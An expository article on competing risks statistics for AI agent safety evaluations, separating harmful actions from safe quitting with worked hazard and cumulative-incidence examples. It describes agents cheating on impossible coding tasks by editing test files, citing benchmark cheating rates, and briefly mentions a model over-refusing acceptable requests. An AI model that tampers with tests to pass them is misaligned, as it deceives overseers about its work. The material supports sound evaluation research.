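# Competing risks models for harmful action and safe quitting in AI agent evaluations

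## How agent episodes end and what a harm rate counts

Competing risks models are statistical methods for processes that can end in more than one way, where one ending rules out another. Medical statisticians use them when, for instance, a patient in a cancer study may die of heart disease before the cancer can return. Safety tests of AI agents have the same structure. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as by running code, editing files or sending messages. During a test, it may do something forbidden, or it may stop first, after which it can do no harm.

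Evaluators often summarize an agent evaluation with a harm rate, the number of runs with a forbidden act divided by the total number of runs. This rate depends on both how readily the model does harm and how long it stays in a position to do so. Competing risks models separate these two factors.

### One task, several endings

In an invented example, a team gives an agent a written specification for a small program that returns the number of days in a month, along with ten automated tests. The agent must follow the specification, make every test pass and leave the test file unchanged, using at most ten tool calls. But one test wrongly requires 28 days for February 2024, a leap year, where the specification requires 29. No program that follows the specification can therefore pass all ten tests.

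The agent spends its first three calls reading the specification, writing the program and running the ten tests, nine of which pass. With the fourth call it opens the test file and finds the contradiction. After that, the runs differ. In one, the agent uses its fifth call to change the 28 in the test file to 29, and all ten tests pass. In another, it tells the user that the test contradicts the specification, and stops. In a third, it keeps rewriting the program and rerunning the tests until it has used all ten calls, with one test still failing and the test file unchanged.

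An *episode* is one run of an agent on one scenario, from its first step until it ends or the evaluators cut it off. A *step* is the unit of episode length. Here it is one tool call, though other evaluators count turns. The *budget*, K, is the largest number of steps the evaluators allow, which is 10 in this case. The *harmful action*, or defection, is the forbidden act the evaluators are looking for, which here is changing the test. Harmful actions vary widely in severity, from doctoring a test to a break-in at another company. *Safe quitting*, or safe abandonment, means that the agent stops, declines to go on or hands over to a person before any harmful action. Here, the agent quits safely if it reports the contradiction and stops. The first harmful action ends the episode for the analysis, so if an agent doctors the test at step five and admits it at step six, the evaluators count the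 episode as a case of harm.

If the tenth test had been correct, the agent could also have finished the job within its permitted limits. That ending is *completion*, and only feasible tasks have it. Some evaluators remove it on purpose, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with two established sets of coding problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. A language model altered the tests, either by changing one expected value or by adding a check that contradicts an existing one, and the cheating rate was the share of these tasks that an agent passed. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench problems with contradictory checks, where agents had up to 50 turns.

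Evaluators must specify what counts as harm, and their rules differ. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) covers 600 episodes on tasks much like the invented one. In one task, the program must recognize palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An episode counted as cheating if the agent made any edit to the test file. It also counted if the final program passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original file, which indicates that the agent wrote a special case for that test. An agent that edits a test and still fails has cheated under this rule, but not under the earlier one that Zhong and colleagues used.

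Safe quitting needs an equally careful definition. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) sorts endings much as above, into authorized completion, safe stopping and "scope escape", an action whose effect falls outside what the operator has sanctioned. It adds a separate ending for runs that an outside monitor shuts down, and a residual label for endings that fit nowhere else, such as an unverified claim to have finished. The February task could easily produce such a claim. Suppose the agent leaves the test file alone, hands in its program with one test failing and announces that all ten pass. It has stopped without tampering, but few people would call that quitting safely, so the evaluators need to decide how to classify it before they count anything.

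An agent also needs a working exit to quit. Bouke reviews an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which an early training version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration. It then tried to give up seven more times. A tally of endings for that run includes no quit, even though the model was plainly inclined to stop.

### Why quitting is not censoring

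The evaluators stopped observing the run that used up its ten calls only because it had reached the limit. Statisticians call it *censoring* when observation stops before an episode ends, leaving its ending unknown. With a budget of 20 calls, the same run might have ended in tampering at step 13 or in a message to the user at step 11.

By contrast, raising the budget to 20 or 2,000 steps would not extend the run that quit at step five. We know how that run ended, and harm can no longer occur in it. Quitting is therefore a *competing event*, an ending that makes the event of interest impossible afterwards.

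Quitting and censoring are easy to confuse because both appear on a results sheet as a run with no observed harm. Standard tools for analyzing the time until a single kind of event offer only two codes, "event" and "censored", so an analyst will naturally code quits as "censored". This treats each run that quit as if it were still going when observation ended and would have later behaved like the runs that continued. Nothing in the data supports that assumption. An agent that has noticed the contradiction and reported it may well differ from one that is still working on the program.

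An agent that quit might have tampered if it had continued, but that is a claim about a different test, one with no option to quit. Watching the actual test for longer could not show whether the claim is true, whereas watching a censored episode for longer would show whether the agent tampered. It is reasonable to ask what quitters would have done, but answering requires either an experiment that removes the option to quit or an assumption that the analyst states openly.

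Some published scores cannot be used to make the distinction. Bouke points out that ImpossibleBench puts every result short of a pass in one category, so an agent that tried honestly to the end is counted the same way as one that deliberately stopped.

### Capability and propensity

A harm rate is supposed to be evidence about a model's *propensity*, how readily it behaves in a certain way, rather than its *capability*. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish what a system tends to do from what it can do. Under the slightly fuller definition in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model is capable of an act if it would usually succeed when it tried. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrain from doing so.

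Capability hardly matters in the February task, since any coding agent can change one number in a file. With more demanding kinds of harm, capability and willingness are harder to separate, because a model that never breaks into a server may be unwilling or may lack the skill. Even cheating on tests takes some skill. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a problem when the original was easier, the reverse of what they had expected. They suggest that an agent may need time to understand a large body of code before it can cheat in it.

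Developers compare propensities across models when they decide on a release. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including self-initiated risky behavior, but worse than Anthropic's more capable recent models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

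European regulators have written such comparisons into their guidance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It lists propensities, such as lawlessness and harmful resistance to goal modification, separately from capabilities as sources of systemic risk. It also allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation, so a mistaken comparison of propensities could exempt a model that should have had one.

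*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 35 scenarios and found misalignment rates ranging from near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to an average of 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn against reading such rates as a ranking of how inclined models are to misbehave. They argue that a single summary rate shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark, and that where situations vary in difficulty, it can confound propensity with capability or with a model's refusal mechanisms. They instead use the theory of psychological testing to estimate a model's tendency from its answers to separate items, without accounting for time. But an agent works through an episode step by step, so a refusal happens at a particular moment, and the harm rate leaves out anything the agent might have done afterward.

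### Two ways to a low harm rate

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt the February task 100 times with K = 10. Each tampers with the test in ten episodes, so each has a harm rate of 10%. Model A never quits, while Model B quits in 85 episodes, always at step five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered by step 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Quit safely by step 10 | 0 | 85 |
| Still running at step 10 | 90 | 5 |
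| Possible tampering count if K = 20 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 15 |
| Possible tampering count if K = 10 and there is no exit | 10 | 10 to 95 |

The last two rows follow from counting episodes, assuming that changing the budget or exit does not affect what the agents do before the change takes effect. A longer budget can add harm only from episodes that were still running. Model A has 90 of these, so its harm rate could in principle reach 100%. Model B has five, so its rate cannot exceed 15% however many steps the evaluators allow. Closing the exit does not affect A, which never used it. B would have to continue the 85 episodes it quit, and nobody has observed what would happen in them.

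Models A and B both tamper in 10% of episodes, but A works for the full ten steps in most episodes, while B usually quits early. B's episodes last between 525 and 575 steps in total, against at least 950 for A, so B tampers nearly twice as often per step. The 10% rate also depends on the choice of denominator, since B tampered in two thirds of the 15 episodes in which it did not quit. The ranges in the table are wide because final tallies don't record the step at which each episode ended. With that record, an analyst can estimate cause-specific hazards, the chance of each ending at a given step among episodes still running, and cumulative incidence, the share of episodes that have ended in a given way by a given step.

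In their main set-up, Zhong and colleagues required agents to work through a fixed number of turns. When they instead let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the same contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 may have been just as willing to cheat as before and only left sooner, or the exit may have changed how it behaved before leaving. Bouke notes that a new option can change an agent's whole course of action, including how often it tries to cheat, and that the two rates alone cannot show which happened. The table's assumption that opening or closing an exit does not change earlier behavior may therefore be wrong.

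None of this makes Model B the worse model. On the February task, a sensible employer would want the agent to report the contradiction and stop, and the designers of these tests have sometimes asked for something close to that. Under the strictest instructions in ImpossibleBench, the agent must stop and identify the flawed tests. In one variant of the tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent has to leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict in its report. Early quitting may be safe behavior that a developer has worked to instill. It is a drawback when the agent ought to do the work, and developers watch for that too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also more often refused requests it should have accepted.

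Whether B's 10% harm rate is the right figure to rely on depends on where B will work. If users can take over whenever B stops, quitting is part of the system and really does prevent harm. If B runs overnight with nobody to take over, and a script restarts it each time it gives up, the 85 episodes that ended at step five would continue, and the test did not measure what B does after that.

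## Hazards and cumulative incidence for episodes with several endings

Once evaluators have logged the step at which each episode ended, an analyst can count the episodes still running at each step and calculate the share of them that ended there in each way. Hazards and cumulative incidence both come from these figures.

### Hazards at a single step

An episode that is still running just before step t may end at that step in harm, safe quitting or completion, or it may continue to step t + 1. The probabilities of the three endings are the cause-specific hazards, which Bouke writes as $e_t$ for harm, $g_t$ for quitting and $s_t$ for completion. The word "cause" comes from mortality statistics, where the endings are causes of death. The sum of the hazards, $h_t = e_t + g_t + s_t$, is the total hazard, the probability that the episode ends at step t in any way. Bouke adds a fourth hazard to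 the sum where an outside monitor can shut a run down.

A hazard is calculated only over the episodes in the risk set, which are those still running and under observation just before the step. Model B in the February task quit in 85 of its 100 episodes, always at step five. Its quitting hazard was between 85% and 94% at that step and zero at every other step. The range at step five arises because between 90 and 100 episodes were still running by then, depending on how many had already ended in tampering.

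Agents act in discrete steps, so a hazard here is a probability. Medical papers usually treat time as continuous and define a hazard as a rate per day or per year, which can exceed one. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) uses the discrete-time definition and lets the hazards vary with each subject's characteristics.

### From hazards to cumulative incidence

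An episode is still running after step t only if it got through every step so far without ending. The probability of that is

$$R(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t),$$

with R(0) = 1, since every episode is running at the start. To end in harm at exactly step t, an episode must first last through the t − 1 earlier steps, which has probability R(t − 1), and then end in harm, which has probability $e_t$. Adding up these products over all the steps in the budget gives the cumulative incidence of harm:

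$$F_E(K) = e_1R(0) + e_2R(1) + \cdots + e_KR(K-1) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e_tR(t-1).$$

Putting $g_t$ or $s_t$ in place of $e_t$ gives the cumulative incidence of quitting, $F_G(K)$, or of completion, $F_S(K)$.

The quitting hazard $g_t$ affects the harm total even though it does not appear in this formula. It is part of the total hazard at every step, so it lowers R. A model that quits more at early steps therefore has fewer episodes left in which to do harm later, and two models with identical harm hazards at every step can have quite different harm rates. The $e_t$ measure how readily each model does harm while it is still working, and $F_E(K)$ measures how much harm to expect from a deployment with this exit and this budget.

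The endings and the episodes still running always account for everything. At step t, the share R(t − 1) still running splits into four parts: $e_tR(t-1)$ ends in harm, $g_tR(t-1)$ in quitting and $s_tR(t-1)$ in completion, while $(1-h_t)R(t-1)$, which is R(t), carries on. Repeating the split from the first step to the last gives

$$F_E(K) + F_G(K) + F_S(K) + R(K) = 1.$$

If the published percentages for the separate endings add up to more than 100%, they cannot all be cumulative incidences.

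### One hundred episodes by hand

The Aalen–Johansen estimator estimates each unknown hazard by dividing the number of endings of that kind at the step by the size of the risk set. It then applies the formula above to these estimates. Shen and Chen (2025), in *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator*, show that these ratios are the maximum likelihood estimates, meaning the values that make the observed data most probable.

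Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, devised the estimator for any process that moves among a finite number of states, such as a patient who goes from healthy to ill and back again. An agent episode is a simple case because it can leave only the "still running" state, and each of its several possible endings is final.

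Suppose evaluators run an agent 100 times on an impossible task, so it never completes the task and $s_t$ is zero throughout. Some runs have a budget of two steps and the rest have three.

| Step | At risk | Harm | Quit | Harm hazard | Quitting hazard | Cut off after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 4% | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 10% | 15% | 30 |

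Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, split the calculation into two stages. The analyst first calculates the share of episodes still running after each step, counting every kind of ending, and then multiplies each step's hazard by the share still running just before that step.

At step 1, all 100 episodes are at risk. Four end in harm and 16 in quitting, so the cumulative incidence estimates after this step are 4% and 16%, and 80% of episodes are still running.

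At step 2, 80 episodes are at risk and 4 of them end in harm, so the harm hazard is 4/80, or 5%. Since 80% of all episodes are still running, this adds 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 percentage points to the cumulative incidence of harm, bringing it to 8%. The quitting hazard is 20%, so the cumulative incidence of quitting rises to 16% + 0.80 × 20% = 32%. The total hazard is 25%, which leaves 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of episodes still running. Twenty of those 60 episodes then reach their two-step budget. They could have done harm or quit at step 2, so they belong in that step's risk set and are removed only afterward. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, used the same convention for patients, treating a death at a given age as coming just before any loss of contact at that age.

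Censoring matters at step 3. Only 40 episodes are at risk, and four of them end in harm, so the hazard of harm is 10%. The analyst multiplies this by 60%, the share of episodes still running after step 2, rather than by the 40% still under observation. This adds 0.60 × 10% = 6 points for harm. Quitting has a hazard of 15%, which adds 0.60 × 15% = 9 points. The final estimates are 14% for harm, 41% for quitting and 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% still running, which add up to 100%.

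After step 2, the 40 observed episodes represent all 60 that were running, so each counts as one and a half. The four harmful actions at step 3 therefore count as six, the six quits as nine and the 30 unfinished episodes as 45. This weighting is valid only if the 20 runs with the shorter budget would have continued much like the other 40. That is plausible if the evaluators assigned the budgets at random beforehand, but much less plausible if they cut short the runs that looked troublesome.

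### Why the simple proportion is too low

The agent did harm in 12 of 100 episodes, so the simple proportion is 12%. This is lower than the Aalen–Johansen estimate of 14% because 20 of the 100 episodes never had a third step. Counting them as harmless through step 3 assumes that the agent would have done no harm at that step. At a hazard of 10%, it would have done harm in about two of them, which accounts for the difference.

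Leaving out the 20 episodes gives 12/80, or 15%, which is too high. Some runs with the two-step budget had already ended in harm or quitting by the time the budget ran out. Those runs stay in the calculation while the runs that were still going are dropped, so the remaining 80 contain too many early endings.

Kaplan and Meier warned against the same mistake with a more drastic example. Researchers test 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. In the first year, 70 of the first group and 750 of the second fail. In the second year, 15 of the first group's 30 survivors fail. If the researchers ignore the 250 items still working when the one-year test ended, they find that only 15 of 850 items, or 1.8%, last two years, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their own method uses both groups to estimate first-year survival (280 of 1,100, or about 25.5%) and multiplies this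 by second-year survival among the items still on test (15 of 30), which gives 12.7%.

When every episode has the same budget and none is cut off early, for instance by a crash, the proportion of harmful episodes is a good estimate of $F_E(K)$ at that budget. The share of episodes still running before each step is then the risk set divided by the original number of episodes, so the risk sets cancel and the Aalen–Johansen estimate reduces to this proportion. Evaluators still need the step-by-step counts to tell how much of a low $F_E(K)$ comes from a low harm hazard and how much from early quitting.

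### Why one minus Kaplan–Meier is too high

Kaplan and Meier wanted to estimate how long things last when observation sometimes stops before the event happens. Doctors lose contact with patients after an operation, and a laboratory may need its test bench for something else before a vacuum tube burns out. Their estimator multiplies together the shares that survive each step, counting these censored items only while they are under observation. With one kind of event, one minus this product estimates the probability that the event has happened.

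An analyst who codes quits as "censored" and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator to the 100 episodes gets a probability of 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.821 of avoiding harm through step 3, and therefore a 17.9% probability of harm. The harm hazards are still 4%, 5% and 10%, but they are applied to different shares of the episodes. The Aalen–Johansen calculation applies the second and third hazards to the 80% and 60% of episodes that were still running, whereas the Kaplan–Meier calculation applies them to 96% and 91.2%, the shares that would have been running if harm were the only way to end.

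Espuny-Pujol (2026) shows in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* that the whole error comes from this difference. The excess at each step is the gap between the two shares multiplied by the harm hazard. In this example, it is (0.96 − 0.80) × 0.05, or 0.8 percentage points, at step 2 and (0.912 − 0.60) × 0.10, or 3.1 points, at step 3. These add up to the 3.9 points between 14% and 17.9%. The excess at each step can't be negative, so the total error never shrinks as episodes get longer.

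After step 1, the Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the 80 episodes still running to represent all 96 that did no harm, including the 16 that quit. By step 3, 40 episodes represent 91.2, so each counts as 2.28 episodes and the four harmful actions at that step count as about nine.

Coding harmful episodes as censored in the same way gives 42.9% for quitting instead of 41%. The harm and quitting estimates add up to 60.8%, but by the correct calculation only 55% of episodes have ended in either way. Espuny-Pujol proposes reporting this total excess, here 5.8 percentage points, as a routine diagnostic, and proves that it is above zero by the end of follow-up in any data set where at least two kinds of ending occur.

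The size of the error depends on when the competing events happen as well as how many there are. Espuny-Pujol adapts an older example with 100 patients, of whom 30 relapse, 40 die without relapsing and 30 do neither within six years. If all 40 deaths come first, the relapses occur among the remaining 60 patients, and one minus Kaplan–Meier gives a 50% risk of relapse. If all the relapses come first, it gives the correct 30%. Quitting would likewise inflate an agent's harm figure if it came early, but not if it came after all the harm. The error can therefore differ between two models with the same final counts of each ending, and distort their ranking.

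Equal follow-up removes the error in the simple proportion, but not the error in one minus Kaplan–Meier. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* uses an artificial example of ten patients followed for seven days. Five become clinically stable, two die and three do neither, so the cumulative incidence of becoming stable is 50%. One minus Kaplan–Meier gives 57%. According to the paper, that figure is hard to interpret clinically because it describes an "alternative" world in which patients cannot die in the hospital.

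### What the Kaplan–Meier figure would mean

For agents, the corresponding alternative world has no way to quit. The 17.9% would be correct there if, at every later step, the agents that had quit would have done harm exactly as often as those that kept going. Kaplan and Meier had such uses in mind, noting that researchers could estimate survival for one category of event "in the absence of the others" by changing which events count as deaths and which as losses.

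Kaplan and Meier also assumed that losses are independent of how long an item would have lasted, and said that this "deserves careful scrutiny". An analyst cannot check the assumption against the log of steps and endings. As they explain, a model in which the two are independent can always reproduce such data, and so can many models in which they are not. For example, the same 100 episodes can fit two different explanations of quitting. The agent may have quit in the runs where it was most cautious, and few of those would have led to harm later. Or it may have quit in the runs where it had found the contradiction in the tests, and would have turned to tampering had it been unable to quit.

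An experiment without the option to quit could help decide between the two explanations, but the evaluator would have to specify how quitting is removed. Prentice, Kalbfleisch and colleagues (1978), who analyzed data of this kind through cause-specific hazards, argued that asking for failure rates with some causes removed is not a well-posed question without such a specification. An evaluator could take away the tool that flags a task for a human, or leave the tool in place and restart the agent whenever it flags a task. An agent might well respond differently to the two, so there is no single "harm rate without quitting" that the 17.9% could estimate.

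Interpreting the cause-specific hazards requires no assumption about what the agents that quit would have done had they continued. A harm hazard of 10% at step 3 means that one in ten of the episodes observed at that step ended in harm there. But the agents that reach step 3 are a selected group, so the rise from 4% to 10% does not show that any one agent became more inclined to do harm during an episode.

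### Software and sampling error

Standard statistical packages do all of this. In R, the cuminc function in the cmprsk package estimates cumulative incidence, and *Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in gamma irradiated B6CF1 mice* used it to separate competing causes of death. The *etm* package by Clements and Allignol computes the general Aalen–Johansen estimator for processes with any number of states. For Python, Shen and Chen point to the lifelines package. The analyst needs one row per episode, with the last step observed and a code for the ending. Quitting and completion must each have their own code, distinct from the one for censoring.

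Step size also matters when an analyst fits a separate model for each ending and combines the results. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) advises checking such estimates on a finer time scale if the intervals are coarse, and comparing them with a direct Aalen–Johansen estimate. An agent's turn may contain many tool calls, so turns could be coarse intervals.

With only 100 episodes, chance matters more than the choice of estimator. By the usual large-sample formula, the 14% estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.5% to 21.5%. The two wrong estimates, 12% and 17.9%, both lie well inside that interval. With 10,000 episodes in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 13.2% to 14.8% and exclude both. The intervals around the wrong estimates would also narrow, but the estimates would stay wrong.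 *High-Dimensional Variable Selection and Prediction under Competing Risks* (2017) recommends the Cuminc function in the R package mstate for computing the intervals. Bouke instead suggests a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of whole episodes, or of groups of episodes that share a task.

### Constant hazards and the largest acceptable budget

The formulas become much simpler if the hazards are the same at every step. The share of episodes still running after t steps is then $(1-h)^t$, and adding up the harm at each step gives

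$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

The part in square brackets is the probability that an episode has ended in any way by step K, and e/h is the share of endings that are harmful. As the budget grows, this probability approaches one and the harm rate approaches e/h.

Bouke applies this result to agents and concludes that if an agent cannot complete a task by permitted means, so that s is zero, the long-run harm rate is e/(e + g), or lower if a monitor can also end the run. Even with a small quitting hazard, some episodes end safely however long the budget, so harm becomes certain in the long run only if the agent never quits and nothing else stops it.

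The harm rate at a limited budget depends on the size of the harm and completion hazards as well as their ratio. Bouke compares two agents with K = 10 and no quitting. The first has hazards of 0.01 per step for both harm and completion, and the second has 0.10 for both. With no step limit, each would do harm in half of its episodes. By step 10, Bouke reports a cumulative incidence of harm of 0.446 for the second agent and only 0.092 for the first (the formula gives 0.0915). The first agent reaches either ending more slowly, so about 82% of its episodes are still running after ten steps. Bouke therefore wants any comparison of the two hazards to be reported with either the total hazard or the budget.

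The formula can also be turned around. Suppose an operator will accept a harm rate of at most ε. If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too long, because the harm rate never rises above e/h. Otherwise the largest acceptable budget is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole step. For Bouke's slower agent and a tolerance of 5%, this comes to five steps. For the faster one it is zero, since a single step already carries a 10% risk.

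The rows below show how much adding a quitting hazard changes the slower agent's outcomes. The hazards of harm and completion stay at 0.01 in every row.

| Quitting hazard per step | Harm by step 10 | Harm with no limit on steps | Largest budget for 5% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 50% | 5 steps |
| 0.08 | 6.5% | 10% | 6 steps |
| 0.16 | 4.8% | 5.6% | 11 steps |
| 0.20 | 4.2% | 4.5% | no limit |

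A quitting hazard of 0.08 cuts the long-run harm rate from 50% to 10% but allows only one extra step at this tolerance. Most episodes are still running during the first few steps, with or without quitting, so harm accumulates at close to 1% per step early on and the benefit of quitting builds up later.

An operator who runs many agents needs a stricter limit on each. If N agents work independently, and one agent's ending does not stop the others, Bouke gives the probability that at least one does harm as $1-(1-F_E(K))^N$. Ten copies of the slower agent without an exit, with ten steps each, would have about a 62% chance of at least one harmful episode. One copy with 100 steps would have about a 43% chance, because it can do no harm after it completes its task. But the agents may not be independent, since they share a model and often a task. Without assuming independence, Bouke's bounds for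 the ten copies run from about 9%, if they all do harm in the same cases, to about 91%, if no two do harm in the same case.

All these results require constant hazards, and Bouke presents the budget limit as a consequence of that model, not as a guarantee. When hazards vary from step to step, he recommends using the full sum and finding the largest K at which it stays within the tolerance. The limit may also fail if the agent knows its budget and behaves differently when it has more steps left, because hazards measured at one budget would then not hold at another.

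The 100 episodes show how much the assumption can matter. Pooling the three steps gives 12 harmful actions and 38 quits over 220 steps at risk. If the hazards were constant, 12.9% of episodes would end in harm by step 3, close to the 14% from the Aalen–Johansen estimator. With no limit on steps, the same pooled hazards imply that 12/50, or 24%, would eventually end in harm. But if the hazards from step 3 persisted, two fifths of the 45% still running would also end in harm, which adds 18% to the 14% for a total of 32%. We can't tell from the data which forecast is better, because observation stopped by step 3 in every episode.

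## How quitting distorts comparisons between models

Constant hazards are a simplification, but they let us calculate exactly how two models compare under different summaries of the same test. Suppose two new hypothetical models, again called A and B, attempt a task that no agent can complete by permitted means. At each step while it is still working, A does harm with probability 0.02 and quits with probability 0.10. For B, both probabilities are 0.01. At any step it reaches, A is therefore twice as likely as B to do harm and ten times as likely to quit.

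Evaluators run both models many times, for up to 20 steps per episode. A's total hazard is 0.12, so $0.88^{20}$, or 7.8%, of its episodes are still running at the end. B's total hazard is 0.02, so $0.98^{20}$, or 66.8%, of its episodes are still running. The other episodes have ended in harm or quitting in proportion to each model's two hazards, so harm accounts for one sixth of A's endings and half of B's.

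| After 20 steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in harm | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Quit safely | 76.9% | 16.6% |
| Still running | 7.8% | 66.8% |

### Four summaries of one test

An analyst could reasonably report any of four figures from this test, and they disagree about which model is worse.

| Summary at 20 steps | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm over all episodes | 15.4% | 16.6% | B, slightly |
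| Harm over episodes that did not quit | 66.5% | 19.9% | A |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 33.2% | 18.2% | A |
| Harm hazard per step | 0.02 | 0.01 | A |

The cumulative incidence $F_E(20)$ is the share of all episodes with this exit and this budget that end in harm. For A it is (0.02/0.12) × (1 − $0.88^{20}$) = 15.4%, and for B it is (0.01/0.02) × (1 − $0.98^{20}$) = 16.6%. Evaluators would probably call this a tie. With 1,000 episodes per model, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. They would need over 6,600 episodes per model for a 95% confidence interval around a difference this size to exclude zero.

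The harm hazard measures how readily a model does harm while it is still working. If the hazard is constant, an analyst can estimate it by dividing the number of harmful actions by the total number of steps at risk. In 1,000 episodes each, A takes about 154 harmful actions over 7,690 steps and B takes about 166 over 16,620 steps, which gives hazards of 0.02 and 0.01 per step. These hazards differ by more than five standard errors, so the 2,000 episodes are enough to distinguish them, even though they were too few to distinguish the harm rates.

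Researchers who study the side effects of drugs call this ratio the incidence density. Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues (2019), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, describe it and the simple proportion as the two measures that field relies on most. They also point out that coding competing events as "censored" is correct for estimating a hazard. An episode in which the agent quits at step five is in the risk set for five steps, whether the quit is coded as censoring or as a competing event. The error arises when an analyst converts the hazard into a probability without using the hazards of the competing events.

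One minus Kaplan–Meier does this, giving 1 − $0.98^{20}$ = 33.2% for A and 1 − $0.99^{20}$ = 18.2% for B. The calculation leaves out the quitting hazards, so A would get 33.2% whether it quit at one step in ten or never. The figure gives the probability of harm in a test with no option to quit only if quitting is independent of later harm. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that this assumption is often unreasonable.

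The Kaplan–Meier estimate of harm in the actual test is more than double the true value for A but only 1.6 points too high for B. In *Competing Risks*, Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove a general result that explains the difference. The excess, as a share of the Kaplan–Meier figure, equals the probability that a competing event comes first, given that the event of interest would otherwise have happened by the time in question. That share is 54% for A and 9% for B, so the error is larger for the model that quits more. A more sophisticated statistical model does not remove the error. In their simulations, neural networks that treated competing events as censoring overestimated risk just as the standard regression model did.

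This kind of error can create a false difference or exaggerate a real one. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock compare Danish patients who had a blood clot in a vein with matched members of the public, who died of other causes less often. The patients' ten-year risk of a major cardiovascular event was 7.5 percentage points higher when estimated by one minus Kaplan–Meier, but only 3.3 points higher by the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

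### What happens when the denominator changes

The most striking figure in the table, 66.5% for A, comes from leaving out every episode that ended in quitting. An evaluator might do this believing that a model that quits has not really been tested. Only 23.1% of A's episodes did not end in quitting, and 15.4/23.1 is about 66.5%. For B, the calculation is 16.6/83.4, or 19.9%.

Statisticians call this quantity the conditional probability function. Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018), in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, define it as the probability that an event has occurred by a certain time, given that no competing event has occurred by then. They think it can be useful where competing events are common, but say it has to be interpreted together with the cumulative incidence.

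On its own, the harm rate among episodes that did not end in quitting is a poor guide to how readily a model does harm, because it selects episodes by their outcome. Suppose model A works for 15 steps without doing harm and quits at step 16. A could have done harm at each of those 15 steps, so they are evidence of restraint, but the evaluator discards them along with the quit. On an impossible task, the rate also rises toward 100% as the step budget grows, for any model with a constant harm hazard above zero, because every episode eventually ends in harm or quitting, and excluding the quits leaves only harm. With 100 steps, A's rate is nearly 100%, even though A does harm in only one episode in six.

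Leaving out the unfinished runs instead of the quits reverses the comparison. An evaluator may regard runs that reached the budget as inconclusive and count harm only over the episodes that ended, which gives 16.7% for A and 50% for B. A then looks one third as harmful as B, whereas dropping the quits made it look more than three times as harmful. With all episodes in the denominator, the two are nearly equal. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, and a reader who sees only "harm rate" cannot tell which denominator the evaluator used.

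### Why the ranking depends on the budget

The two models nearly tie because the evaluators happened to set the limit at 20 steps. The table below gives their cumulative incidence of harm at other step limits.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 steps | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 steps | 12.0% | 9.1% |
| 17 steps | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| 18 steps | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| 20 steps | 15.4% | 16.6% |
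| 50 steps | 16.6% | 31.8% |
| 100 steps | 16.7% | 43.4% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 50.0% |

A team that tested with five steps would conclude that A is much more dangerous than B, while a team that tested with 100 steps would conclude that B is more dangerous, by an even wider margin. Both teams would have counted correctly, and each model behaves the same way in both tests.

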